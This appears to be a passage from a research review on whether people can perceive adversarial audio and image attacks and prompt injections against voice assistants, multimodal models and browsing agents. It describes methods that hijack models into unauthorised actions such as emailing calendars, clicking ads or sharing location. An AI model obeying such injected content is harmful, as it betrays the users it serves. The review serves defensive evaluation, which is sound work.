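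Designing the attacks for a room removed most of the benefit of masking. Only three of 50 answers (6%) called the masked room clips clean, compared with one answer for the version without masking. Even so, all the participants transcribed the spoken sentences correctly in every version, so people who plainly heard the perturbation passed the same kind of test that Schönherr and colleagues used to show that a command was hidden. Two people heard extra words in the masked room version but could not identify them, and one described them as a kind of echo. Another person correctly heard the word "please" from the hidden command in a baseline clip.

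The noisier versions didn't reliably work in a real room either. When the researchers played the attacks through a loudspeaker in a small office, none at first produced the exact target sentence, although some produced individual words from it. The unmasked room attack succeeded in 8.4% of attempts after the researchers matched its simulated echoes to that office. It was the only attack that worked through the air, and it was of the type that listeners found most conspicuous. The version that people most often called clean never worked even with simulated echoes.

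### What trained ears could hear

Speech-denoising software removes background noise from video calls and may eventually do the same in hearing aids. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, added perturbations that made four such models turn clear speech into gibberish. Because listeners had detected earlier perturbations shaped by masking thresholds, they lowered their own thresholds by a further 12 dB. They also accounted for how a loud sound masks fainter ones just before and after it.

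Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers at an industrial laboratory, most of whom normally work with high-quality headphones, listened to three of the models' attacks. In an ABX test with 12 pairs of five-second clips, they were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarzer and colleagues analysed these answers more carefully than most, allowing for differences both between people and between clips because all the participants heard the same 12 pairs. The one-sided 95% lower limit was 47.8%, so the average was not significantly above guessing. Treating the 180 answers as independent would have made the result significant. The researchers acknowledge that a less conservative test might find a difference, and call their evidence preliminary.

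That caution is justified. The lower limit is 11 points below the average of 59%, and if the uncertainty is similar in the other direction, the true score could be as high as 70%. Under the assumptions used earlier for d′, 59% in an ABX test also corresponds to about 75% in a test where people pick the altered clip from a pair. Scores also varied a lot between people and between clips, so some listeners may have heard some perturbations quite clearly.

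Still, this is the best evidence in these studies that an imperceptible attack can work. The listeners were experts and had the original to compare with, yet they did only slightly better than guessing. The listening study used a tighter limit on perturbations than the standard 12 dB reduction. When the researchers simulated playback in a room, they had to relax the limit to 6 dB below the usual thresholds, and could hear slight crackling. They thought the crackling would be hard to tell from ordinary distortion, but the listening study didn't include those versions.

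Users would also notice the attack's effect on the model's output, not just any audible perturbation. Participants could understand almost nothing of the speech the attacked models produced, so someone on a call would know at once that something had failed, even if they couldn't hear the perturbation.

### Knowing more than they can write down

Lepori and Firestone showed with garbled voice commands that a transcription test can also underestimate what people understand. Their full results show how common this partial understanding was. In the last two columns, about half would be above 50% if everyone were guessing.

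| What listeners did | Correct answers | Listeners who scored above 50% | Clips that scored above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose which of two clips contained English | 70.6% | 92.9% | 51 of 54 |
| Judged whether a single clip contained English | 62.2% | 91.0% | 91 of 108 |
| Chose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% | 79.3% | 19 of 20 |
| Did the same, but saw the two words only after the clip | 67.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
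| Chose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 81.9% | 18 of 20 |

Most participants did better than guessing, so these averages don't come from a few people with unusually sharp hearing. Answers to nearly every clip were also more accurate than guessing.

In the third experiment, someone who saw "medicine" on a button might have thought of the phrase "laughter is the best medicine", replayed the clip and only then heard the words. In the fourth, Lepori and Firestone therefore hid the options until the clip had finished, and the score stayed the same. The sums were a harder test in another way, because a person who misheard either number would usually get the wrong answer.

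The figures for missing words probably overstate slightly how well people would do outside the experiment. Lepori and Firestone chose the 20 phrases that people had most often recognised as speech in the second experiment. For the sums, participants knew that they would hear two digits and either "plus" or "minus", so they had few possibilities to consider. A bystander would not have that help, although the owner of a voice assistant knows roughly what kinds of command it accepts.

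These clips began as clear speech and kept some of its patterns, while the perturbations in Schönherr and colleagues' study were calculated to influence a model and hidden under other sounds. The numbers from one therefore don't apply to the other, but researchers could use the same method to test hidden commands. After playing a clip, they could show people the hidden command alongside another one and ask which was in the recording. If a large enough group scored close to 50%, that would be much stronger evidence that the command was unintelligible than a blank transcription would be.

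### A defence that makes attacks audible

Eisenhofer and colleagues assumed that attackers will always find some adversarial recordings that work, so their defence, DOMPTEUR, aims to make the perturbations audible. It works in three steps:

1. It calculates the masking threshold of the incoming recording and deletes every component that does not exceed it by a chosen margin.
2. It discards frequencies outside the main range of speech, for example below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.
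3. It passes the rest to a speech recognition model trained on recordings filtered in the same way, so that the model learns to manage without the missing parts.

The researchers tested the filtered system against an attacker who knew how the filtering worked. With strong filtering, the noise in successful attacks was on average 24.33 dB stronger than in masked attacks on the ordinary system, or about 270 times as powerful, and it was stronger than the speech.

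In the MUSHRA test with 355 people, the version they heard explained about 77% of the variation in their ratings. That figure partly reflects the inclusion of the untouched original and a deliberately noisy anchor among the six versions, since those two would have received very different ratings even if the defence had done nothing. A more relevant result, reported by Eisenhofer and colleagues, is that listeners easily distinguished attacks on DOMPTEUR both from the originals and from attacks on the ordinary system. This is very likely correct, given how loud the perturbations were and that the researchers had picked the least noisy examples.

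The paper argues that an audible attack is still possible but loses much of its impact in practice. The impact is reduced only if someone is there to hear the attack and knows what to do.

The filter also made attacks fail more often, so some of its protection does not depend on a listener noticing them. The table shows how many of 50 attempts succeeded with birdsong or music as the carrier.

| System and attack | Birdsong | Music |
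|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 50 | 45 |
| Ordinary system, with the perturbation hidden by masking | 5 | 3 |
| DOMPTEUR, no margin | 50 | 50 |
| DOMPTEUR, 6 dB margin | 31 | 45 |
| DOMPTEUR, 12 dB margin | 5 | 3 |

With DOMPTEUR set to a 14 dB margin, the researchers found no successful attack on any of 50 speech recordings, but the word error rate for ordinary speech rose from 5.55% to 7.83%. Having to hide the perturbation from listeners also strongly constrained the attacker. Under that requirement, attacks on the undefended system failed about as often as attacks on DOMPTEUR with a 12 dB margin.

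When nobody is listening, however, the attacker has no reason to use an adversarial perturbation. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can always replace the recording with the command spoken aloud, and no system can reject that without also rejecting its owner's commands. A defence that forces attacks to be audible therefore gives very little protection in an empty room. A system used there needs some other check on who is giving the command or what the command is allowed to do.

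### Listening tests since 2025

Researchers studying attacks on audio-language models, which accept sound directly and respond to it, have recently begun asking listeners new questions. In a study in *AudioJailbreak* (2025), 30 English speakers heard clips and chose whether each contained no instruction, a harmful one, a harmless one, or one they couldn't make out. They chose "harmful" for 77% of plain recordings of harmful requests and 83% of undisguised jailbreak recordings.

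These questions test whether people recognise what the attacker wants, so they suit a claim that the instruction is unintelligible, not that the clip is inconspicuous. The 77% is also a useful baseline. Listeners labelled only that share of the harmful requests as harmful when nothing was disguised, so a disguised attack should get credit only for bringing the rate below 77%.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), which is also about jailbreaking audio-language models, bases its claim that its perturbations are subtle partly on the fact that the original and altered waveforms look the same when plotted on top of each other. This is weak evidence about hearing, because a perturbation too faint to see on such a plot can still be heard as a clear hiss during pauses in the speech.

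*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes AudioShield, which alters speech to protect it from automatic transcription. In its listening study, 53 people rated the quality of 25 clips from 1 to 5 without knowing that any had been altered. Quality is a reasonable measure for a tool that people would choose to use on their own voices. But the statistical test covered only whether AudioShield sounded better than three competing methods, not how it compared with unaltered speech.

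*GhostPrefix* (2026) comes closer than most of the other studies to the situation of an unsuspecting bystander, because its participants were not looking for tampering. Its attack is a short sound that resembles everyday noise and plays before the speech. The researchers mixed these sounds with real traffic, alarms and door knocks, told 20 participants that all the clips were normal recordings, and asked them to rate how natural each one seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions may have encouraged people to accept odd sounds as real, so the ratings are meaningful only when compared with those for the genuine recordings. The question also drew attention to how natural each sound was, so the study can't show whether someone busy with another task would have noticed the attack at all.

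## Image injection: when a person sees the picture and when nobody does

An attacker who puts an instruction in a picture may need a person not to notice it before a model reads it. How the picture reaches the model determines whether anyone looks at it and what they are doing at the time.

### What the first study assumed about the user

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that an innocent user passes the attacker's picture or recording to a chatbot. The attacker has full knowledge of the model but doesn't know what the user will ask, and cannot see or influence the rest of the conversation.

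The paper's only requirement was that the content of the picture or sound should not change significantly, so that the chatbot could still discuss it. That is close to the loosest of the five standards. The paper sets no limit on the size of the change in either medium, reports no measurements of it, and includes no tests with viewers or listeners. It is therefore evidence that an altered file can steer two open-source chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, but not that a user would pass the file on without suspicion.

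The user also sees the reply. In one version of the attack, the chatbot outputs a message that sends the user to a malicious website. The message has to be believable because the attack depends on the user reading it. In the other version, the first reply contains the planted instruction, and the researchers suggest that rewording the instruction could make it less obvious.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried adding written text to pictures and spoken commands to recordings, but neither worked on the two chatbots, so they turned to perturbations. Newer models are much better at reading text in pictures, so an attacker can now either write the instruction in the picture or hide it in a perturbation.

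### Four ways a picture reaches a model

| Setting | Who sees the picture before the model acts | Standard for the attacker | What a paper must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user uploads it | The user, normally without the original | Inconspicuous; imperceptible if the user has the original | People who handle the picture during an ordinary task report something odd about as rarely as people who get the unaltered one |
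| A user watches an agent browse | The user, in passing, as part of a page | Inconspicuous on the page, and the agent's actions must not alarm the user either | People who supervise the agent stop it about as rarely as they stop it on unaltered pages |
| An agent fetches it unattended | Nobody | None | The attack works and the agent really does act without a person |
| A moderator reviews it | Someone checking it against a platform's rules | Inconspicuous, or plausible if the moderator checks for tampering | Reviewers with their usual time and tools approve altered and unaltered pictures about equally often |

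One picture can pass through several settings. For example, a reviewer at an advertising platform might check a banner before it appears on a page where a user is watching an agent. The attacker then has to get past both the reviewer and the user, who look at the banner in quite different ways.

### Readable text or a faint perturbation

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between stealth and control. An instruction written in a picture gives the attacker close control over the model's output, but people can read it. A faint perturbation is harder to see but gives less precise control. It may cause a model to mistake the scene in a photograph for a different one, but it rarely makes the model produce a particular sentence.

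Their attack combines very faint lettering with a perturbation. They tested it on commercial models without access to the models' internals, using 100 pictures for each of two tasks. In the first, the model was supposed to describe the picture, but the attacker wanted it to output a recommendation such as "Search ICML website". In the second, the model was supposed to answer a question about the picture, but the attacker wanted it to output "None of the above".

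| Model | Recommendation instead of a description | Attacker's answer to a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The lettering seems to improve control. Without it, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o on the first task fell from 74% to 54%. But the control is looser than it appears from these percentages, because a reply counted as a success if another language model scored its similarity to the attacker's text above 0.3. GPT-4o's replies averaged 0.34 on the first task and 0.82 on the second.

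Ding and colleagues define invisibility as an L∞ limit of 16 levels out of 255 for the lettering and perturbation together. They state that this keeps the injected prompt imperceptible, but they did not test it with viewers. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who were looking for alterations, caught most changes made with half that limit. Letters are also coarser than pixel-sized grain, so they are easier to see at the same strength. A busy user might still miss them, but the limit alone is not evidence of that.

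The reply is also more likely to reveal the attack in the description task than in the multiple-choice task. Someone who asks for a description and gets a suggestion to search for a conference website will probably realise that something is wrong. A user could accept "None of the above" without suspicion because it is an ordinary answer to a multiple-choice question.

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, attacked GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, using only text instructions printed on ordinary photographs. An attack succeeded if the model output the attacker's text instead of describing the photograph. The table shows the best result for each way of colouring the letters.

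| Colour of the letters | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple | 100% |
| One colour, close to the average of the surrounding area | 64% |
| A separate colour for each letter, close to the background behind it | 25% |
| Each pixel blended with the pixel behind it | 10% |

The abstract describes the 64% as success "under stealth constraints". Nagaraja and colleagues say the change must be small enough to be nearly invisible to the human eye, but they give no figure for this limit. In practice, stealth means low contrast between the letters and the background. They mention mean squared error as a way to estimate distortion but report no values, and they didn't ask anyone whether the text was visible.

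The text was probably visible in many of the pictures. The letters in the 64% condition were 20 levels brighter than the average colour of the area. Against a mid-grey background on a standard monitor, such letters give off about 37% more light than the background, which is enough for people to read text of a reasonable size. The researchers also favoured smooth areas because models read text more easily there, but people also notice changes more easily in those areas.

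The 64% may not carry over to a real upload either. The model received each photograph without a question, so no user request competed with the printed instruction. Wording tailored to the objects in each photograph also contributed to the 64%. Without it, the same colouring succeeded 41% of the time.

Both papers conclude that stealthier attacks succeed less often, and the success rates fit that conclusion. But neither paper tested whether people notice the attacks, so they can't show how much success an attacker gives up to get past a user. A study could find out by making the same attack at several strengths and reporting, for each, how often the model follows the injected instruction and how often a person doing an ordinary task reports something odd.

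### An altered advertisement on a trusted page

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots. The attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls one picture, about 300 pixels square, on a trusted website and wants the agent to click something the user didn't ask for. In one example, the user tells the agent to add a series to a watchlist, and the attacker tries to make the agent click a button in an advertisement.

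In a test of how suspicious the pages looked, thirty people each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE and the other with a rival attack, and had to pick the malicious one. According to the paper's text, participants picked MIRAGE only 8 times, but the results table adds up to 22 of 300 choices, or about 7%. The 8 seems to be the count for just one of the five rivals, a fake pop-up.

With either number, MIRAGE clearly looks less suspicious than the rivals, but the rivals are easy to notice. Four of them put readable text on the page, and the fifth covers the whole screen with noise. People had to choose the more suspicious screenshot from each pair. Even if everyone who saw a MIRAGE page by itself thought the advertisement looked wrong, most would still choose the other page when it had a command printed across it.

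The study had no unaltered pages, so it can't show whether people could tell a MIRAGE page from a clean one. It also doesn't show whether a user browsing for an ordinary purpose would miss the picture, which is what this attacker needs.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures can be noticeable on a plain, light background. They don't explain how they selected the screenshots for the study, so participants may not have seen any such cases. The similarity scores don't show whether people would notice the pictures either. MIRAGE had the lowest average LPIPS, at 0.068, but the fake pop-ups, which are meant to be seen, scored only 0.093.

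The study also leaves out the platform's own checks. A reviewer who approves advertisements would see the picture by itself, perhaps enlarged, with no cruder attack beside it.

The attack's high success rates depend on access that many attackers lack. With full access to the model, the researchers got the agent to select the attacker's action and button in 70% to 97% of tasks, depending on the model. When they made the pictures with one model and tested them on another, the average success rate was about 10%, with 8% on GPT-5.4 and 13% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The viewer study used pictures made with full access, so it doesn't show how an attack that worked reliably on those commercial models would look.

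### What a watching user can catch

Dai and colleagues recommend that users authorise an agent's critical actions instead of letting it work unsupervised. Some agents already ask for authorisation. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked users for confirmation in sensitive situations.

A confirmation request can stop an attack even if the user noticed nothing about the picture. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tests agents with everyday requests, such as help with messages or emails, while the screen shows harmful instructions, including ones to delete local files or email private data. A user who only wanted help with messages could refuse a request to delete files without knowing what had prompted it. Users are less likely to object to an action that resembles their own request, such as a click on another button on the same page.

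Confirmation also works only if the user learns what the agent is about to do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The planted instruction makes the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

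The same competition included eight scenarios for agents that work from screenshots, with the injected instructions in sidebars, advertisements and other places an attacker might control. A user who watches every step could notice an unexpected click, but one who reads only the final report might not. A paper that relies on the user as a safeguard should therefore state what the user sees and when. If the agent writes its own confirmation requests, an attack that misleads the agent might also make those requests misleading, so it would be safer for separate software to describe the action.

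*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* has a useful design for testing people who watch agents. Participants watched recordings of Operator completing tasks, without knowing the study was about dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. They could pause the video to simulate the agent's confirmation requests. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement.

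In this design, someone who isn't paying attention approves everything. That is realistic for an agent that continues until somebody stops it, but would exaggerate the risk for one that waits for a click. Researchers studying injection could put an altered advertisement in some of the recordings and compare how often people disagree with the agent's actions.

### Disclosures from real products

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a 2025 disclosure from the browser company Brave, Chaikin and Sahib reported related vulnerabilities in Perplexity's Comet and other browsers with built-in AI assistants. They concluded that indirect prompt injection is a systemic problem in these browsers. Brave competes with the companies that make them, but outsiders can check the disclosure by repeating the attack.

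A disclosure like this is good evidence that a product is vulnerable, but weaker evidence that the instruction is "unseeable" to users, because a demonstration doesn't measure what people see. There is more reason to think that people would miss the image-scaling attack from Trail of Bits, since the instruction appears only in the smaller copy that the model receives.

An attack can also do harm before the user has time to react. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Brave's warning that if someone is signed in to a bank or email account in their browser, just asking the assistant to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data. The post may be on the user's screen the whole time, but the user asked for a summary to avoid reading it closely.

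When an agent fetches pictures by itself, an attacker can use bright purple letters, which worked better than faint ones in Nagaraja and colleagues' tests. Obvious text is therefore not a reason to dismiss such an attack.

An attacker may have other reasons to keep a perturbation faint. Ding and colleagues point out that filters may catch written instructions more easily, and that somebody might look through the agent's records later. A paper that gives either reason should test the attack accordingly, against filters for the first and with people who examine such records for the second.

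### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether criminals calculate perturbations the way researchers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords or money.

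In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot prove a negative, and they call for better forensic methods. Their sample consisted of pages that left the detector uncertain, so their search could have missed an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. A faint perturbation would also be easy to overlook in a manual inspection.

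They explain the pattern mainly by the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team made the fewest attempts, 320, but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-place team made 608 attempts and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of adversarial machine learning. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of attempts, but a criminal may care more about the hours of work.

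This research predates most agents that read screenshots. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence, but it reports no new search for such evidence. If attackers weigh effort the same way in image injection, they would normally write the instruction in the picture as plain text and calculate a perturbation only when that fails. Faint lettering would be an easy option when a user might look, because it needs little computation and no access to the model's internals.

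A phishing page, much like a picture that a user uploads, has to fool a person as well as a detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pages fool people. They showed 470 people in the United States screenshots of 15 web pages each, seven legitimate and eight phishing, and asked them to judge each one. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw adversarial ones, including four kinds that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and some that criminals had used to get past a commercial detector.

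| Page | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86% and 88% in the two groups |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Phishing with added typing errors | 85% |
| Phishing with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Real phishing that got past a commercial detector | 63% |

Typing errors helped people recognise the phishing pages, but a new background did not, even though it changes far more of the screen. In the comments that the researchers analysed, 69 of 93 about the misspelt pages mentioned the errors, while only 3 of 89 about the background pages mentioned the background. The comments alone would be weak evidence, but people also caught the pages with a new background about as often as ordinary phishing pages, which supports the same conclusion.

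Yuan and colleagues conclude that the three changes unrelated to spelling don't make a page more suspicious. Their data are consistent with that but don't establish it, because the 95% confidence interval for the visible password extends to an increase in detection from 51% to roughly 62%. The participants also knew the study was about phishing, so they probably caught more of the pages than they would have in ordinary life.

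People who said they visited a brand's site sometimes or frequently were slightly worse at judging pages for that brand, perhaps because they were overconfident. Similarly, a user who uploads a familiar kind of picture may not check it more carefully than a stranger would.

The real phishing pages, which criminals had used and which had got past a commercial detector, were easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. But people who had been warned still answered wrongly 37% of the time, so a page like this can still be worthwhile for an attacker if enough people visit it.

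## Audio injection: when the user is within hearing

An attacker can get sound into a voice assistant by tampering with a recording that the user later gives it, such as a voice message, or by playing a sound near the device while the user is talking to it. In both cases the user may hear the attack, and the attacker doesn't control everything the assistant receives.

### What the attacker gives up

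In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole request, whereas AudioHijack (Chen et al.) assumes an outsider who can alter only the recording. The user adds a typed or spoken instruction that the attacker never sees or hears, so the same file has to work whether the user wants a transcript, a summary or the name of a song. The file also has to sound innocent, because the user gives it to the model. These requirements conflict because controlling the reply precisely under unknown instructions usually takes a larger perturbation, which is easier to hear.

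According to *PhantomSound* (2023), most existing attacks on voice assistants assume that users will neither notice the attack nor speak to their assistant during it, and most fail if the user does speak. Playing an imitation of the user's voice aloud doesn't solve this, because the user can hear it and intervene. *PhantomSound* therefore adds its perturbation to the user's own spoken command, so that the two reach the microphone together.

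### AudioHijack's success rates

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on 13 models that take sound directly. They made 15-second recordings, each meant to produce a particular reply, such as a refusal to help, a false claim or a phishing link. They tried each recording with 100 user instructions they hadn't used to make it.

The abstract reports average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour. Both extremes come from the tests of unauthorised tool use, which covered only three models and averaged 96% for one version of a web search and 79% for listing the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker. For the other five kinds, the averages across all 13 models ranged from 84% to 94%. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to hijack, with success rates between 15% and 42%.

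The tests of those five kinds covered only 130 combinations of model and target reply, each tried with 100 instructions, for a total of 13,000 trials. This is good evidence that the attack can work when the attacker didn't foresee the request, but weaker evidence about how much success depends on the choice of carrier.

### A high signal-to-noise ratio with a different reference

AudioHijack reshapes the recording so that the change resembles the echo of a room, instead of adding hiss. Chen and colleagues call the result "highly imperceptible to users". The table compares their scores for AudioHijack on speech with those for two ordinary attacks that add noise.

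| Attack | Compared with | SNR | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise with a limited peak | The original | 9.87 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Added noise with a penalty on its total size | The original | 22.15 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| AudioHijack | The original with natural echo added | 29.27 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

Unlike the other scores, AudioHijack's compare the altered recording with an echoing recording instead of the original. Chen and colleagues call this a fair comparison, with some reason, since even natural echo changes a waveform so much that SNR against the original becomes useless. But the comparison leaves out the largest change AudioHijack makes, which is the added echo, so the 29 dB figure doesn't measure whether people would notice it. The paper's own definition of the attack requires the altered recording to be similar to the unaltered carrier, which has no added echo.

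*AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, shows how much the SNR depends on the reference. It used echo-like perturbations against systems that transcribe speech, detect keywords or identify speakers. The SNR was below −4 dB against the original speech, meaning the difference had more than twice the power of the speech, but between 18.7 and 30.3 dB against naturally echoing speech. Clips with only natural echo scored about as badly against the originals as the attacks did.

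AudioHijack's scores therefore support the narrower claim that the attack adds little beyond an ordinary echo. Even so, a PESQ of 3.16 is well below the top of the scale and only slightly better than the 3.0 for the hissing Polish speech described earlier.

The scores also cover only five of the 13 models and none of the tool-use attacks, so they don't show how natural a recording sounds in an attack that, for example, makes an assistant email somebody's calendar.

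### The listening test that AudioHijack lacks

Chen and colleagues state that their experiments involved no human subjects, so the claim about users is a prediction from metrics. Taken literally, it is probably false, because a user with the original could compare the two versions and hear more echo in the altered one. It would be more useful to test whether the altered recording is inconspicuous.

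A researcher could give the voice-message task described earlier to three groups. One would receive the original message, another the original with natural echo, and the third the AudioHijack version. The group with natural echo would show how much of any suspicion comes from the echo itself. The choice of message also matters, because echo is common in meeting recordings but strange in a studio podcast or a song the user knows well.

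The test should include long recordings. AudioHijack also worked when it altered only 15 seconds of a longer clip, although its success rate fell from 97% with a one-minute clip to 58% with a ten-minute one. If a voice echoes for only those 15 seconds, the listener can partly judge it against the rest of the recording. But someone who plays only the first minute may never hear the altered part.

Whether a user would notice the audio doesn't matter in the paper's scenario, where an agent fetches audio unattended. If the agent's model follows spoken instructions, the attacker can record one without disguising it.

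### How well listeners recognise an artificial echo

*AdvReverb* provides the closest available listening evidence. In its listening test, 30 graduate students and university staff heard clips both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and through earphones. Each person scored 96 clips from 0 to 100 for how likely they thought each clip was to be a noisy adversarial example rather than a clean one.

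The paper summarises these scores with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off score where the share of clean clips judged adversarial equals the share of adversarial clips judged clean. It is 0 if listeners separate the two perfectly and 0.5 if they are guessing. The last column converts each rate into the forced-choice score it would imply under the same bell-curve assumptions as for d′.

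| Attack | Clean clips used for comparison | Equal error rate | Implied forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, limited peak | Originals | 0.07 | 98% |
| Added noise, penalty on total size | Originals | 0.06 | 99% |
| Masking threshold | Originals | 0.28 | 80% |
| Masking threshold, adapted to the DOMPTEUR filter | Originals | 0.07 | 98% |
| AdvReverb | Originals with natural echo | 0.37 | 68% |
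| AdvReverb, adapted to the DOMPTEUR filter | Originals with natural echo | 0.22 | 86% |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.33 for AdvReverb, which matches neither figure in the results.)

The rate of 0.37 is good evidence that people find it hard to tell AdvReverb from natural echo. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the attack works "without being detected by humans", because listeners still did noticeably better than guessing. The adapted version, which the attacker would need against a system that uses the filter, was considerably easier to recognise.

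The comparison with masking is less reliable. Listeners had to tell masked attacks apart from dry originals, but they had to tell AdvReverb apart from clips that also echoed. If the echo made people suspicious of both kinds of clip, the equal error rate would be high even if neither sounded clean. It doesn't measure how suspicious an echoing clip would seem among dry recordings, which is what matters to a user who normally receives dry ones.

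These results can't replace a test of AudioHijack either. The two attacks use the same idea and have similar SNRs, but AudioHijack has to control a much more complicated model whatever instruction the user gives, and it may alter the sound in different ways.

### Noticing a sound and understanding it

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plays a command near a phone while its owner is talking to the phone's assistant. They tested ten kinds of sound in three families. Some were inaudible, including one based on DolphinAttack. Others were garbled or noise-like, and the rest were speech in a foreign language, in a dialect or at an altered speed.

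The researchers recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory for the listening study, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, who had all passed a hearing check. Each volunteer asked a commercial Doubao AI Smartphone to check the weather and plan a travel route while the researchers injected another command. With ten trials for each family of sounds, the study produced 600 judgements. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the trials were supposed to know when or how an attack would happen.

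Liu and colleagues recorded separately whether volunteers perceived something abnormal (awareness) and whether they understood the injected command (comprehension). They plot the rates in a chart and describe them only in general terms in the text. The table combines those descriptions with average results from a separate benchmark, in which they digitally mixed attacks with user speech and gave the recordings to 11 models.

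| Injected sound | What volunteers noticed and understood | Model followed the attacker | Model completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% |
| Inaudible | Low awareness, low comprehension | 71–82% | 12–34% |
| Garbled or noise-like | High awareness | 6–76% | 18–42% |
| Foreign, dialect or altered speed | More awareness than comprehension | 42–72% | 17–28% |

The abstract states that the experiments with volunteers confirm the attacks' "high stealth". That fits the inaudible sounds, but the volunteers often noticed the garbled ones. Liu and colleagues argue that garbled sounds would blend into a noisy street. They may be right, but the study's results are evidence against treating these sounds as stealthy in general.

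Foreign speech is different because people can hear a voice without becoming suspicious. A stranger speaking another language is ordinary in a café, but the same voice in an empty kitchen would alarm the owner, whether or not they understood it. Comprehension also depends on which languages the listener knows, so a comprehension rate measured in one laboratory doesn't apply to a city where many people speak the language.

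The study has no baseline for awareness, since all 600 trials contained an attack. Each of the 20 volunteers took part in 30 trials and would probably have started listening for anomalies after the first few. That makes low awareness of the inaudible attacks more convincing, but a sample this small doesn't rule out a minority who would hear them. The equipment might also reveal the attack, since the inaudible version needed a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker.

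*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) is an earlier study that tested awareness separately from comprehension. In it, 25 people listened three times to each of six altered recordings. After the first hearing, the researchers asked whether they had heard anything abnormal. They then told the listeners that the recording contained a voice and asked for any words they had heard, and finally offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing.

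This is good evidence that the commands were unintelligible, but not that they were unnoticeable, because a recording that sounds like noise can be very noticeable. The paper nonetheless concludes that the recordings "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans".

Tests of whether users notice or understand the audio don't measure what they do next. A phone's owner could hear static, suspect nothing and carry on. A study could let participants cancel the request or mute the phone, and compare how often they do so with and without an attack.

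### When the consequences give it away

Even if nobody hears an attack, the assistant's behaviour can reveal it. A user who asks for a travel route and doesn't get one has a reason to check the phone. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the models correctly completed 75.95% of the users' own requests without an attack, and 25.22% on average with one.

The attack based on DolphinAttack, which people are least able to hear, was the most successful, with models following it 81.55% of the time. It also interfered most with the user's request, which the models completed in only 11.55% of cases.

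However, users may put a wrong answer down to the assistant's usual mistakes, since nearly a quarter of requests failed even without an attack. Some models also carried out both the attacker's instructions and the user's request. Under the other inaudible attack, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker 86.5% of the time and completed the user's request 51% of the time. If both percentages refer to the same recordings, the model must have done both in at least 37.5% of them. Those users would have received what they asked for and might have had no reason to check.

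Users may also notice an attack on the screen. In a demonstration on the Doubao phone, the assistant opened a map app, started sharing the owner's location and sent the link in a text message. An owner looking at the screen could see this happening, but one whose phone was lying on a desk might not find the message until later.

The same applies to AudioHijack, which makes the model produce the planted instruction as part of its reply. Anyone would notice an assistant that starts talking like a pirate, one of the effects Chen and colleagues tested. Users are less likely to suspect an attack when an assistant claims that a recording is empty, because assistants sometimes make that mistake without being attacked.

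Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked a model to check its own replies for signs of injection. It caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies. It was better at catching openly malicious replies, and almost never caught refusals or claims that it couldn't hear the audio. The study tested a model rather than people, but it suggests that an attack that imitates an ordinary malfunction is harder to recognise from its result.

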